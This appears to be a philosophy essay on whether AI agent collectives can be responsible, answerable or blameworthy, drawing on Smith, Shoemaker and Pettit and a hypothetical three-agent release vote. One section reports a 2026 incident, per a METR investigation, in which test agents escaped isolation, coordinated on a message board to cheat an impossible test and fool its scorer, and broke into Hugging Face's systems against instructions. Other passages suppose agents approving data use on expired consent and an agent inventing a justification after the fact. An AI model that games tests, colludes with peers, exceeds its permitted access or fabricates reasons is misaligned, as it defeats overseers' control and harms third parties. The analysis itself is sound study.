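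OCD is a problem for Smith's theory as well as for the 2011 version of Shoemaker's. A woman who won't touch door handles seems to judge that they are contaminated and that this is a reason to avoid them, so on the rational relations view she appears answerable for avoiding them. Smith calls this a serious concern. She says she would try to show that genuine phobias and similar disorders lack the right connection to the person's judgments, but she doesn't work this out in the 2012 paper, and the problem remains until someone does.

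### Anniversary with a tiepin

To separate accountability from answerability, Shoemaker contrasted Martha's quiet disappointment over the carnations with her fury over the affairs. Smith changes the first case so that Martha gets exasperated and gives George a tiepin every year to see how he reacts, or one day bursts out, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. George's conduct is the same. If her resentment makes the case one of accountability, then George has become accountable because his wife lost her patience, which is hard to believe. On Smith's account, both failings reflect his judgments. The affairs are more serious because they show contempt for the most basic demands of a marriage, whereas the carnations show only that he gives little weight to his wife's tastes.

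Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, makes an argument that could serve as a reply. He agrees with Strawson that responsibility depends on our responses, but he means the responses that something merits, which may not be the ones it gets. He compares responsibility to humour. A comedian is funny if he merits amusement. Laughter alone doesn't make him funny, since the people laughing may have bad taste. Similarly, Martha's outburst can't make George accountable. If his carelessness merits anger, he was accountable even while she kept quiet, and if it doesn't, her outburst was unfair.

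This removes the absurdity, but it also weakens the original pair of cases, because they mainly describe how Martha reacts. On Shoemaker's later view, anger fits slights, and a husband who ignores his wife's hints year after year may well be slighting her. The carnations may therefore merit anger, in which case Anniversary is not an example of someone who is answerable but not accountable.

Shoemaker's stronger reply to Smith concerns regard for other people, which accountability requires. He holds that regard is a way of perceiving them that is not sensitive to evaluative judgment. *Empathic Control?* distinguishes regard from what people control by choosing and from what they control by judging. Suppose I judge that a colleague's feelings matter as much as mine, but I don't see that my joke has hurt her. Shoemaker would say that if I am responsible for not seeing it, this isn't because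 I judged badly. Smith would reply that what people notice generally reflects what they think important, so my failure to notice shows how much her feelings really matter to me.

The question of whether a spontaneous reaction can embody a judgment about reasons underlies the disputes about fear, love and regard. Smith sees this as the issue that divides her from Shoemaker, and in 2012 she thought no experiment had settled it.

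If Shoemaker is right about regard, some autistic people may be answerable but not accountable. In his 2018 summary, he adds psychopaths to this group because they can make certain evaluative judgments. So the man who cheated his neighbour may be answerable for other choices, such as how he invested her money, even if he isn't answerable for ignoring her fear of poverty. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, thinks that Shoemaker has given too little reason to require these special competences, and without them we may not be able to tell the forms of responsibility apart.

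### Deserved harm

Other philosophers resist Shoemaker's theory in different ways from Smith. Some, Shoemaker reports, think accountability is the only real kind of responsibility, and attributability is merely a matter of being a moral agent, someone who can do good and bad things. Others accept that there are several kinds but study only accountability, because it may expose people to harsh treatment that needs a justification. Shoemaker finds the second attitude baffling, given how much character matters to us.

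Rudy-Hiller, in *It’s (almost) all about desert*, traces the disagreement over kinds of responsibility to a dispute about whether moral responsibility is essentially about the harm or suffering that wrongdoers deserve. He calls those who think it is "retributivists" and those who think it isn't "Strawsonians". Retributivists regard accountability as the kind that matters because they assume that accountable people can deserve to suffer. Strawsonians are interested in how people respond to one another in ordinary relationships, and it would be surprising if so many different responses all required the same conditions.

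Rudy-Hiller thinks the Strawsonians have a strong case that resentment is not a mild form of punishment. I can decide to punish someone, but I can't decide to resent him, any more than I can decide to believe it is raining. I may also resent him without wanting to hurt him. And punishment requires authority over the person punished, which adults don't normally have over one another. Rudy-Hiller therefore proposes dividing the subject into "retribution studies", which would ask what could make people deserve harm, and "interpersonal studies", which would examine the responses that belong to relationships.

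This helps to explain why philosophers so often talk past one another, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Smith and Shoemaker, since Rudy-Hiller counts both as Strawsonians. Shoemaker's more recent work fits the label. In his 2024 book *The Architecture of Blame and Praise*, he argues that we can justify blame without appealing to desert. Rudy-Hiller expects disagreements among Strawsonians to continue but sees no need for anyone to "go to the barricades" over them.

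Customers can resent the standing collective without doing anything to it. If the company restricted the collective's permissions to punish it for the release, the company would be imposing a burden and would have to justify that separately. An argument that an AI collective is a fit target of blame would therefore not show that anyone may sanction it.

### Separate conditions and separate kinds

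Pluralists often claim both that the relations have different conditions, so that an agent can meet the conditions of one but not of another, and that they are different kinds of responsibility. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, someone may be qualified to drive a car but not a lorry, and we can describe this as two kinds of qualification or as one kind with an easier and a harder test.

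Watson, who started the debate, is hard to classify. He accepts that the kinds of responsibility have different conditions, since he makes control a condition of accountability specifically. But he also makes attributability a condition of accountability, so Shoemaker thinks it is misleading to call him a pluralist. Watson has since apologised for speaking of "faces" of responsibility, and regards full responsibility as one thing with two aspects.

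Smith rejects both claims, though she allows that the conditions may sometimes differ. If being responsible meant being a fit target of eternal damnation, she says, the conditions would be much stricter, and this might be a distinct conception of responsibility. Legal punishment may also have extra conditions. But she places disappointment, resentment, indignation and open reproach on a single continuum, and thinks they all share one basic precondition, answerability. Customers might respond to the release in any of these ways.

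To show that an AI collective can be answerable without being open to blame, a philosopher needs to show only that it lacks a capacity that blame requires and answerability does not. Showing that its critics are hypocritical would not be enough, since someone else could still appropriately blame it. She can then say either that the collective has one kind of responsibility and lacks another, or that it has a single kind but only in part. Either way, the customers would have the same reason not to resent it.

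Shoemaker argues that whether there are three kinds of responsibility is more than a verbal question. People whom we exclude from the community of responsible agents often lose other things too, such as recognition, respect and emotional engagement with others. If someone with dementia is responsible in some way, he thinks, treating her as not responsible at all does serious moral harm. This is a good reason to care about the question in human cases. It applies to an AI collective only if the collective would lose something by being excluded, and nobody has shown that it would.

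Defenders of a unified account could also make answerability more demanding. Smith leaves open whether an answerable agent must have chosen what she did or shown a morally significant quality of will. If answerability required real concern for other people, a collective that lacked it would be neither answerable nor open to blame.

### If Smith is right

Suppose the standing collective's log shows why A and C counted the data use as authorised. The customers' consent had expired, and both agents wrote that the old consent was good enough because asking again would delay the release. Suppose also that this was the collective's own judgment, so it is answerable for it. On Smith's account, the collective already meets the basic condition for blame. Following Scanlon, she assigns the remaining questions to the "ethics of blame": how serious the failing was, how the critic is related to the agent,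 and perhaps whether the critic has the standing to complain. The customers seem to have a better claim to resent the collective than a stranger who reads about it in the news. The company may be badly placed to reproach it, since the company chose the premise vote and profits from quick releases.

Shoemaker would also ask whether the collective can take the customers seriously. In his 2018 summary, he ties this ability to both emotional and cognitive empathy, and the collective might judge that the customers' interests matter without having anything like emotional empathy. The customers could then fittingly disapprove of its judgment and ask it to defend what it did, but their anger would be misplaced.

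Smith's account can also lead to the opposite conclusion about AI collectives. Many people would say that three programs and a charter are the wrong sort of thing to resent. If they are right, and Smith is right that answerability is enough to make an agent a possible target of resentment, then the collective isn't answerable. The reasons in its log would explain the release, but they wouldn't be anyone's attempt to justify it. So someone who accepts a unified account doesn't have to blame AI collectives, but can't consistently treat the log as the collective's own justification while insisting that the collective could never be a fit target of blame.

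## Attributability: when an act is the collective's own

Smith and Shoemaker disagree about what follows if the release reflects the collective's own judgment that expired consent is good enough. Whether it does is a separate question. The willingness to accept expired consent might instead belong to A, the model that runs the agents, the company that wrote the charter, or whoever asked for the release.

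### What ownership requires

Under Shoemaker's test, an act must express the agent's cares or commitments. For a collective to meet this test, it must have a commitment, meaning a settled way of weighing one consideration against another that is part of the group's arrangements and outlasts changes in its membership. The act must also come from that commitment through the group's usual way of deciding. If an engineer forges the vote tally and ships the software, the release does not express the collective's commitments, whatever its charter contains.

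We can look for such a commitment by changing one thing at a time. If the collective would have made the same decision with a different member or model, but a different decision with a different charter or log, the commitment belongs to the group. The same act can be attributable to more than one party. A decision to skimp on safety can reflect badly on both a manager and her firm, and the release may likewise show something about both the collective and the company.

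Suppose the standing collective's log records nine cases of expired consent during the year. The members argued about the first and let it through. A majority has let through each one since, citing the earlier cases. Halfway through the year the company replaced the model that runs C, and the new C read the log and followed the practice.

A seems the most likely source of the practice, since only A wanted this release. The company could test this by rerunning the nine cases with another agent in A's place that reads the same charter and log. If a majority still accepts expired consent, the practice isn't A's. If the practice disappears because C had only been deferring to A, the release expresses A's laxity.

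The leniency may also come from the underlying model. To test this, the company could show the same cases to a fresh copy that has seen neither the charter nor the log. If the copy accepts expired consent, the leniency came with the model, and any group built from it would probably have been lenient. If the copy recommends asking the customers again, and only agents that have read the log approve the data, the practice developed within the collective.

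The company chose the premise vote, but the vote doesn't explain why A and C thought old consent was good enough. If the charter had included that standard, the leniency would be the company's and the collective would only have applied it. The company may also have made the practice partly its own if its managers read the log all year and let the practice continue.

Finally, suppose a product manager had asked for the release by Friday, and the agents tend to conclude that data use is authorised whenever a request has a deadline. The release could still be the collective's own act despite the manager's influence, because giving way to people in a hurry can itself be a trait of the collective. Similarly, a clerk who signs anything for a customer who shouts has a weakness of her own.

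The temporary collective does much worse on these tests. Its agents had no log to consult, so any leniency came from the model or the instruction. Even if the company ran the script a hundred more times and got the same result in ninety, each run would create a new collective, so the regularity would belong to the script and the model. The release can still reflect on the company that wrote the script.

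### A behavioural test for collective agency

The tests above depend on telling a group's goal apart from its members' goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* makes part of this idea precise with a behavioural criterion, on which a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Some philosophers also require the members to have thoughts about one another's minds, but the paper treats the group as a black box and has no such requirement.

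A causal game represents a group as a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each item has a mechanism, the rule that determines it. For a decision, the mechanism is the decision-maker's policy, such as "release if both checks pass". A decision-maker counts as an agent with a certain goal if its policy is a rational response to the other mechanisms, whatever they are, given that goal. A rational response is usually the policy that serves the goal best.

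This definition is too easy to satisfy. A stone would count as an agent whose goal is complete indifference, because every policy serves that goal equally well. The researchers therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy changes in response to at least some change in its circumstances.

The next step is causal abstraction, which says when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. The detailed model has all the members in it, and the simple model has a single agent in their place. Suppose we change something about the members, such as how much they mind delays. We can work out what the members would then do and summarise the result. Or we can translate the change into a change to the single agent and work out what that agent would do. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same answer for every change that the translation covers. In simplified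 notation:

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

Here V is what happens in the detailed model, V* is what happens in the simple one, τ translates outcomes, and ω translates changes. The condition is demanding because it covers what the group would do if things were different, as well as what it has done.

The researchers apply it to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest. Neither part aims at the reward. But an accurate critic scores each action at its expected reward, so the actor chooses what a single reward-seeking agent would choose, even if someone changes the rewards or the effects of the actions. The researchers prove that the single-agent model is valid here, so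 the whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

Sharing a goal does not always turn two agents into one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair does behave like a single agent here if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

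The researchers also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever else changes and the simple model keeps all the information that the group's decision depends on.

To measure collective agency, the researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefited from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world's total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then weakened the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with only five agents, one for each country, could predict the new pollution levels. A neural network learned from 1,000 of these changes how to translate a change in the citizens' preferences into a change in their country's, and was tested on another 500. The researchers compared its errors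 with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments remove the incentive to lie, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
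| Median | The country picks the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | A citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was partly guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' benefits has exactly the form that the researchers used for a country's goal. The five-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the network's learning. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. With a random dictator, the outcome depends on whose preferences happen to count, and the network found no translation that beat the baseline.

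But if the same citizen decided every time, the country would behave exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences, and a five-agent model could in principle predict it perfectly. By this measure the country would be a highly unified agent, although its pollution policy would express one person's will. So a high score can show that a group acts as one without showing whose commitments it acts on. To find that out, we still have to replace the members and see whether the pattern survives.

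The researchers acknowledge that different goals can also fit the same behaviour. A collective that approves releases quickly might value speed, or it might be avoiding complaints from managers, and the two motives reflect on it differently. They don't claim that pursuing goals rationally is all there is to agency. They suggest applying the method to language-model agents but have not tested it on any. A negative result might be the most useful for attributability, because if nobody could predict the standing collective's releases by treating it as one agent, it would be hard to say what commitment of its own the release expressed.

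### Why tracing a failure doesn't settle whose act it was

Failure attribution can also show how much each member contributed to an outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) offers a mathematical way to divide causal responsibility among agents. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4.

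The method holds some cars to what they did and supposes that the others do their best to prevent the crash:

- If both cars brake, the chance of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- If only the first car fails to brake, it is 0.6.
- If only the second car fails to brake, it is 0.2.
- If neither brakes, it is 1.

Each car's share is its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the risk, averaged over the two orders in which we can add the cars. The first car adds 0.48 if we add it first and 0.8 if we add it second, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

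For the release, the same method gives each agent, including B, a share of one third, because it took all three agents' votes to guarantee it. For example, if A and B vote as they did but C tries to stop the release, the authorisation gets only A's vote and fails.

The members' shares always add up to the whole, so nothing is left over for the collective. The method would give the same thirds to the standing collective, the temporary one, and three strangers who had never exchanged a message. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and an engineer can fix the system without doing so.

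Finding the step that went wrong does not settle whether the act is attributable to the collective. An engineer might trace the release back to the first log entry that accepted expired consent. That entry might have been a single lapse that later members copied without weighing it themselves. Or the members might have argued about accepting expired consent, compared it with other cases and adopted it as their policy. The engineer would find the same first step in either case, but the release is attributable to the collective only in the second.

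### Copies of one model

One objection to attributing acts to AI collectives is that their members are often copies of the same model. On this view, if A, B and C all have the model's character, the group has no character of its own, and asking three copies is like asking one agent three times.

This is sometimes right. If the three agents always agree, and a single copy gives the same answers, the collective adds nothing. But copies often behave differently because they have seen different evidence or have different jobs. A, B and C could all be copies of one model and still vote as they did. The two agents stuck at 0 have the same goal, yet together they do something a single agent with that goal would never do.

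The same happens with people. Five equally frugal sisters might run a generous charity because its deed obliges them to spend all its income each year. If five spendthrifts replaced them, the charity would still give the same amount. The generosity is the charity's, or perhaps the founder's, but you couldn't discover it by studying the sisters' characters. Likewise, the model's character settles whether an act is the group's own only if it can explain what the group does without the group's rules, records and division of labour.

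### Values that designers set

A second objection is that a machine's values are not its own, because its designers put them there. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses this to argue against holding machines responsible, in the sense of treating them as open to praise or blame. He grants that machines seem to meet the usual conditions as well as companies do, since they can choose between options, pursue goals and represent harms. But he compares design to covert manipulation. If someone secretly implants in me the desire to hurt a neighbour, I may do exactly what I want and still not be responsible, because I didn't come by the desire freely. Designers similarly determine what a machine wants and how it chooses.

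The argument could apply to companies too, since their founders also design them. Courtenage exempts companies because they are made up of people, whose wills lie outside the company's design. A board can decide that the company should care about the environment because its members do, so the company's will is only partly a product of its design. He thinks manipulation excuses only if it is total. A machine may have human users and administrators, but they are not parts of it, so he does not exempt it.

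An AI-only collective doesn't qualify for the exemption either. Its members are machines whose wills, on Courtenage's view, are wholly bound by their design, so they have no freedom to pass on to the group. The standing collective can change its practices, but he argues that a machine revises itself on the basis of its original design.

His exemption has a consequence for mixed groups. Suppose the company replaces B with an employee who votes just as B did. The collective now has a human member, so its design would no longer excuse it, even though she judged the authorisation correctly and opposed the release. It would be strange if the collective became responsible for the release because it now included someone who thought the release was wrong.

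Courtenage's argument is about control, which Watson required specifically for accountability. JoJo didn't choose the upbringing that made him cruel, but Watson still thought the cruelty was attributable to him. A hypnotist overrides values a person already has, but an agent usually has no earlier values for its designers to override. This makes design more like JoJo's upbringing than like hypnosis.

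This answers the objection only for agents whose values are rich enough to form a character. Courtenage mentions a system that sorts faces according to whether the person may be lying. It can't add a category or stop out of disagreement with the method, so what it does seems to express only its makers' purposes. He allows that a machine with a very general design, such as a robot that has to learn from happy people how to make others happy, might one day be free enough to be responsible. But he doesn't say how general the design would have to be. The standing collective falls somewhere in between. The company set the rule and the vote but not the practice of accepting expired consent, and I doubt that anyone there would recognise that practice as part of the collective's design.

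### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information. METR reports that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

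OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

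The attack grew out of a project to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They set out to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

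There is a fairly good case that the cheating project was a collective's own. It continued as agents came and went. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. Some agents also gave up their own chances for the project. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that agents recruited "sacrificial" peers to end their runs early so that the others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had no reason to agree.

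Still, an agent might make this sacrifice because the model is disposed to help its peers, in which case it would express the model's character. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, well before this group existed, so the habit of forming groups probably came from the model. The division of labour and the shared mistake about the scorer are more likely to be features of the group, since they developed on the board.

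The attack looks less like a single act. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another confirmed it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours took part. METR describes no decision by the board as a whole. Several agents appointed themselves coordinators and gave others particular jobs, but the newcomer that had organised much of the cheating project was not one of the main coordinators.

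The board had some rules for group decisions, such as calls to hold off and vetoes, but agents applied them unevenly. In one small team, an agent noticed that a shared file had vanished while the agent in charge of it was unresponsive. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The absent agent later thanked it. Elsewhere, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. The decision to replace the file is easier to attribute to a collective than the attack is, because the agent followed the team's procedure.

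The attack seems closer to the act of many similar agents at once, with several organised teams among them, than to an act of the board as a whole. Groups often act without deciding to. Employees can act for a company by pursuing its established aims, and the attack served the board's established aim of understanding the scorer. But that aim also explains why each agent would join on its own account. Agents that arrived while the attack was under way joined very quickly, which suggests that they didn't need a history with the group to do so.

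The attack might also be attributed to OpenAI, which built the agents, set the test and, as one researcher pointed out, trained them to collaborate in certain cases. But the instructions told the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target software. Breaking into another company's systems violated those instructions, so the attack doesn't express what OpenAI asked for, although it may reflect badly on how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

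METR's findings should also be read with caution because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, and it warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated, so it could not run the kind of test needed to judge ownership, such as putting different agents on the same board and seeing whether they would also attack. It could, however, trace messages to their senders. From a random sample of 100, it estimated that the agents whose transcripts it held were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Investigators can therefore identify which agent wrote almost any message but still disagree about whether a collective attacked Hugging Face.

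## Answerability: when a collective can answer for its reasons

Suppose the leniency about expired consent really was the standing collective's own. A customer whose records the software misused writes to ask the company why the collective released the software.

An engineer could tell the customer what caused the release. A and C voted yes on the authorisation, the premise vote turned the members' answers into a release, and the word "Friday" in the product manager's request may have made a yes more likely. The customer could accept all this and still want to know why it had seemed all right to use her records. The engineer has given her explanatory reasons, the causes of the release, but she is asking for a justifying reason, something the collective took to count in favour of the release. In Smith's sense, the collective is answerable if the customer's question makes sense.

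*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, divides reasons more finely. Normative reasons actually favour an act, motivating reasons are the considerations the agent acted on, and explanatory reasons explain why the act happened. In these terms, the customer wants the collective's motivating reason, and she will probably reply that it was not a normative one. In an example the book cites from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, John does something because Peter betrayed him. The betrayal is what John takes to favour his act, while his knowledge of the betrayal explains it. The manager's deadline could have played either role. A may have weighed the consequences of missing it, or the word "Friday" may have shifted A's answer without A treating it as a consideration.

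Research on explainability in AI mostly identifies what caused an output. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "explanation" or "justification", and quotes a survey that ties explanation to whether people can understand how a system operates. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security, says that explaining a group of agents means tracing which agent did what and how their collaboration produced the result. Engineers can adapt tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input influenced an output, by treating a message from another agent as one of the parts. Such a tool might show that the old log entries influenced C's vote more than the consent records did. It couldn't show whether C thought the entries were good grounds, since a stray word that C never considered could have just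 as much influence.

Asking for a justification is also different from blaming. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about the people who direct AI agents. They first owe an answer, either a justification (the conduct wasn't wrong) or an excuse (it was wrong, but they aren't to blame). They are open to blame only if they can give neither.

### Being moved by reasons

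Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can deal with it through words. Such an agent forms its beliefs and intentions in response to reasons, and it speaks for itself in a way that commits it to what it says. In other work he calls the underlying capacity "discursive control". An agent has discursive control if it acts on reasons it finds compelling and can discuss those reasons openly with others.

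He contrasts this with training a dog, where praise and scolding work whether or not the dog knows what we are doing. An employer who tried to condition an employee this way would probably have to hide it, because she would resent the attempt and might defy him once she noticed. Giving someone a reason still works when she knows exactly what you are trying to do.

The company could stop the collective from accepting expired consent in two ways. It could retrain the model that runs the agents, which involves no exchange of reasons with the collective. Or it could pass on the customer's objection, and the members could vote differently because they found it sound. With language models, it is hard to tell whether a message persuaded the members or they simply complied with it, because orders and arguments both arrive as text. The company could test this by sending the members a bad argument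 in the same confident tone and from the same sender. If it changed their votes as often as the good one did, they would be responding to the tone or the sender rather than the reasoning.

An agent can pass such a test without being wise. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call an agent weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. A collective that accepts expired consent nine times could meet this standard if it would refuse when a customer had explicitly withdrawn her consent.

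### Four conditions

For the collective to answer the customer, four conditions should hold:

1. The collective has judgments of its own.
2. The reasons it states are the ones that guided what it did.
3. Someone or something is entitled to speak for it.
4. Its later conduct changes when others show that an answer was bad.

The second follows from what a justifying reason is, and the others draw on Pettit's account of corporations.

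**Judgments of its own.** Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma and can resolve it only by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole. The standing collective does this within each decision through the premise vote, but a group that only stores its members' opinions does not. In the design described by *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025), several models work on the same task without seeing one another's output, and the system keeps every answer. This helps expose disagreement, but at that stage the record contains only the models' separate answers.

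Pettit asks for more than a consistent formula. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group ruled by majority vote borrows its mind from a mechanical procedure. Pettit replies that a group can make up its own mind if its members can notice and correct conflicts among its views. For example, after every vote they might check the result against what the group has already accepted. The standing collective partly meets this condition. Its members read the log and cite earlier cases, but its charter has no rule for resolving conflicts between entries.

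The collective's most general reason for the release is that the tests passed and the data use was authorised. We can be sure this reason guided the act, because the premise vote would have stopped the release if either finding had gone the other way. Some engineers want to build whole systems on this principle. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a design that gives a machine explicit, ranked reasons and derives what it should do from them, so the derivation is the justification.

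The general reason won't satisfy the customer, though. She will ask why the collective counted the use as authorised, and its answer depends on A and C's written claim that asking again would delay the release. The company can test whether this was the reason by giving the collective cases in which asking again would take five minutes. If it still accepts expired consent, avoiding delay was probably not its reason.

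Pettit argues that the spokespersons a corporation appoints can settle what it intends, not just report what its members think. If the proper officers sign a contract to repay a debt, the shareholders can't later say that the officers misread the company's intentions, because signing under the company's rules settled what the company intended. The officers' authority comes from the other members, who commit themselves to act on the officers' words.

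The standing collective's charter names no spokesperson, and the log, though a good record, can't answer follow-up questions. The company might assign the job to a fourth agent, D, which reads the members' answers and writes one reply. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a similar "representative agent", instructed to combine the other agents' responses into a single coherent conclusion. That instruction is fine for exam questions, but a representative that must always find one coherent view may report one when the group has none. D's words would also need to bind the others. If D promised the customer that the collective would ask for fresh consent next time, and A, B and C went on voting as before, D would have been speaking only for itself.

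The most active member cannot simply take on the role of answering for the collective either. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes one agent on a message board of AI agents as a major coordinator of the project but not its "sovereign author". Observers are tempted to look for a leader who chose the goal, because a story with a leader is easier to follow. An answer from one of the self-appointed coordinators in the Hugging Face incident would likewise have had no special authority.

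**Responding to a bad answer.** Suppose the log also shows that the collective reruns any test more than a month old, even when this delays a release. The customer asks why avoiding delay justifies relying on old consent but not on an old test. The collective might accept her objection, record it, and refuse the next expired consent, or it might defend a relevant difference between tests and consent. If it apologizes graciously but then accepts a tenth expired consent for the same reason, it has not answered her.

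Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count learning among an agent's capacities, meaning that the agent notices when events don't match its expectations and revises them. They allow that an organised group of agents can have agency of its own. Responding to the customer would require more than this kind of learning, because the release might have gone exactly as the collective expected and still have been unjustified. No published experiment seems to have shown an AI collective a flaw in its stated reason and then tracked its later decisions.

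The fourth condition concerns a capacity, so a collective can fail once and still meet it. People often lose an argument and carry on as before, yet they are still answerable. Someone who dies a minute after doing wrong was answerable too, although he never got the chance to change.

This matters for the temporary collective, which ended before anyone could object. It fails the third condition because it never had a spokesperson. But it might have given up the release if someone had raised the objection before the vote. Rerunning the script with the objection included wouldn't show whether it would have, since each run creates a new collective.

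### Three replies to the customer

Imagine that the company forwards the customer's question and she receives three replies.

A writes the first reply: "I thought your earlier consent was good enough." This may be honest, and A's vote did help carry the authorisation, but it is only A's opinion. If she had written to B, B would have told her that the data use was never authorised and that B had opposed the release. She can hold each member to its own view, but neither reply would explain why the collective acted.

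The second reply comes from an agent that the company started after the complaint to explain the decision. It receives the votes and the outcome, and writes that the collective weighed her privacy against an urgent security fix. The release did include a security fix, and this might have been a decent reason, but no member mentioned it. The agent has composed a story that makes the decision look reasonable.

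When reasons are invented, it is also easy to give different people different ones. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025), a theoretical work on how groups choose, describes an organiser who justifies a single decision to two people, citing a different principle to each. At least one of them may be deceived, and neither can tell from the outcome alone. They may find out by comparing explanations, inspecting the rule, or checking whether the explanations stay consistent over many decisions. The customer could likewise ask to see what the company told its auditor.

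The third reply quotes the decision log. Both checks passed by two votes to one. On the authorisation, A and C followed earlier entries, the first of which accepted expired consent because asking again would delay the release. This reply has the best claim to be the collective's answer because the collective recorded these reasons before the release and its members used them to decide later cases.

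Reading the log entry to the customer is still an incomplete answer. Pettit distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it. If I report my beliefs as I would report someone else's and then act against them, I can say that I must have misread my own mind. If I avow a belief, I give up that excuse, and if I act against it I have to say that I changed my mind and explain why. Someone who reads out the log entry is only reporting, and the customer also needs to know whether the collective stands by the entry now. The collective could tell her by putting her objection to a vote and treating the result as binding, which would lead it either to defend the old reason or to withdraw it. Until then, she has accurate information about why the collective released the software, but nobody will defend the decision to her on its behalf.

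### A reason that no member accepts

In the original release, A at least accepted the reason the collective gave. Suppose the company adds a third requirement, that a security review is complete, and the votes go as follows.

| | Tests passed? | Data use authorised? | Security review complete? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
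| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (0 to 3) |

The collective's reason for releasing the software is that all three requirements are met. Every member thinks one of them isn't, so no member accepts that reason or would have released the software.

The reason still guided the act, since the collective would have held the software back if it had rejected any of the three findings. The collective can also partly defend the reason. If the customer disputes the security review, B and C can show her the evidence that convinced them, and two members can do the same for each of the other findings. Courts with several judges sometimes rule in this way, and we still ask the court for its reasons.

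But discursive control involves being moved by reasons that one finds compelling, and it is hard to say who finds this one compelling. None of the members thinks the collective should have released the software. It seems odd to call a reason the collective's own when nobody in it would give that reason for the same act.

In my view, whether the collective can answer for its reason depends on whether it had a chance to notice that its findings conflicted with its members' views on the release. Pettit's check after each vote would have shown the members that all three opposed the release. They could then have reopened one of the findings, or let the release go ahead because they thought it more important for the collective to act on its published findings than on its members' hunches. In the second case, the collective could avow the reason, and the members could defend their decision to be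 bound by it. If a script counted the votes and shipped the software before any member saw the totals, the findings guided the release much as a thermostat's reading guides the heating. The customer would then do better to ask the people who installed the script.

The members may also agree on a finding for different reasons. Suppose A counted the data use as authorised because it thought the old consent was good enough, and C because it misread the contract as allowing the use. The collective has judged that the use was authorised, but it has no judgment about why, since no vote covered that. If the customer asks why, she can get A's reason or C's, but the collective has none. A collective can answer only for matters that its procedures let it decide.

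### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the output?

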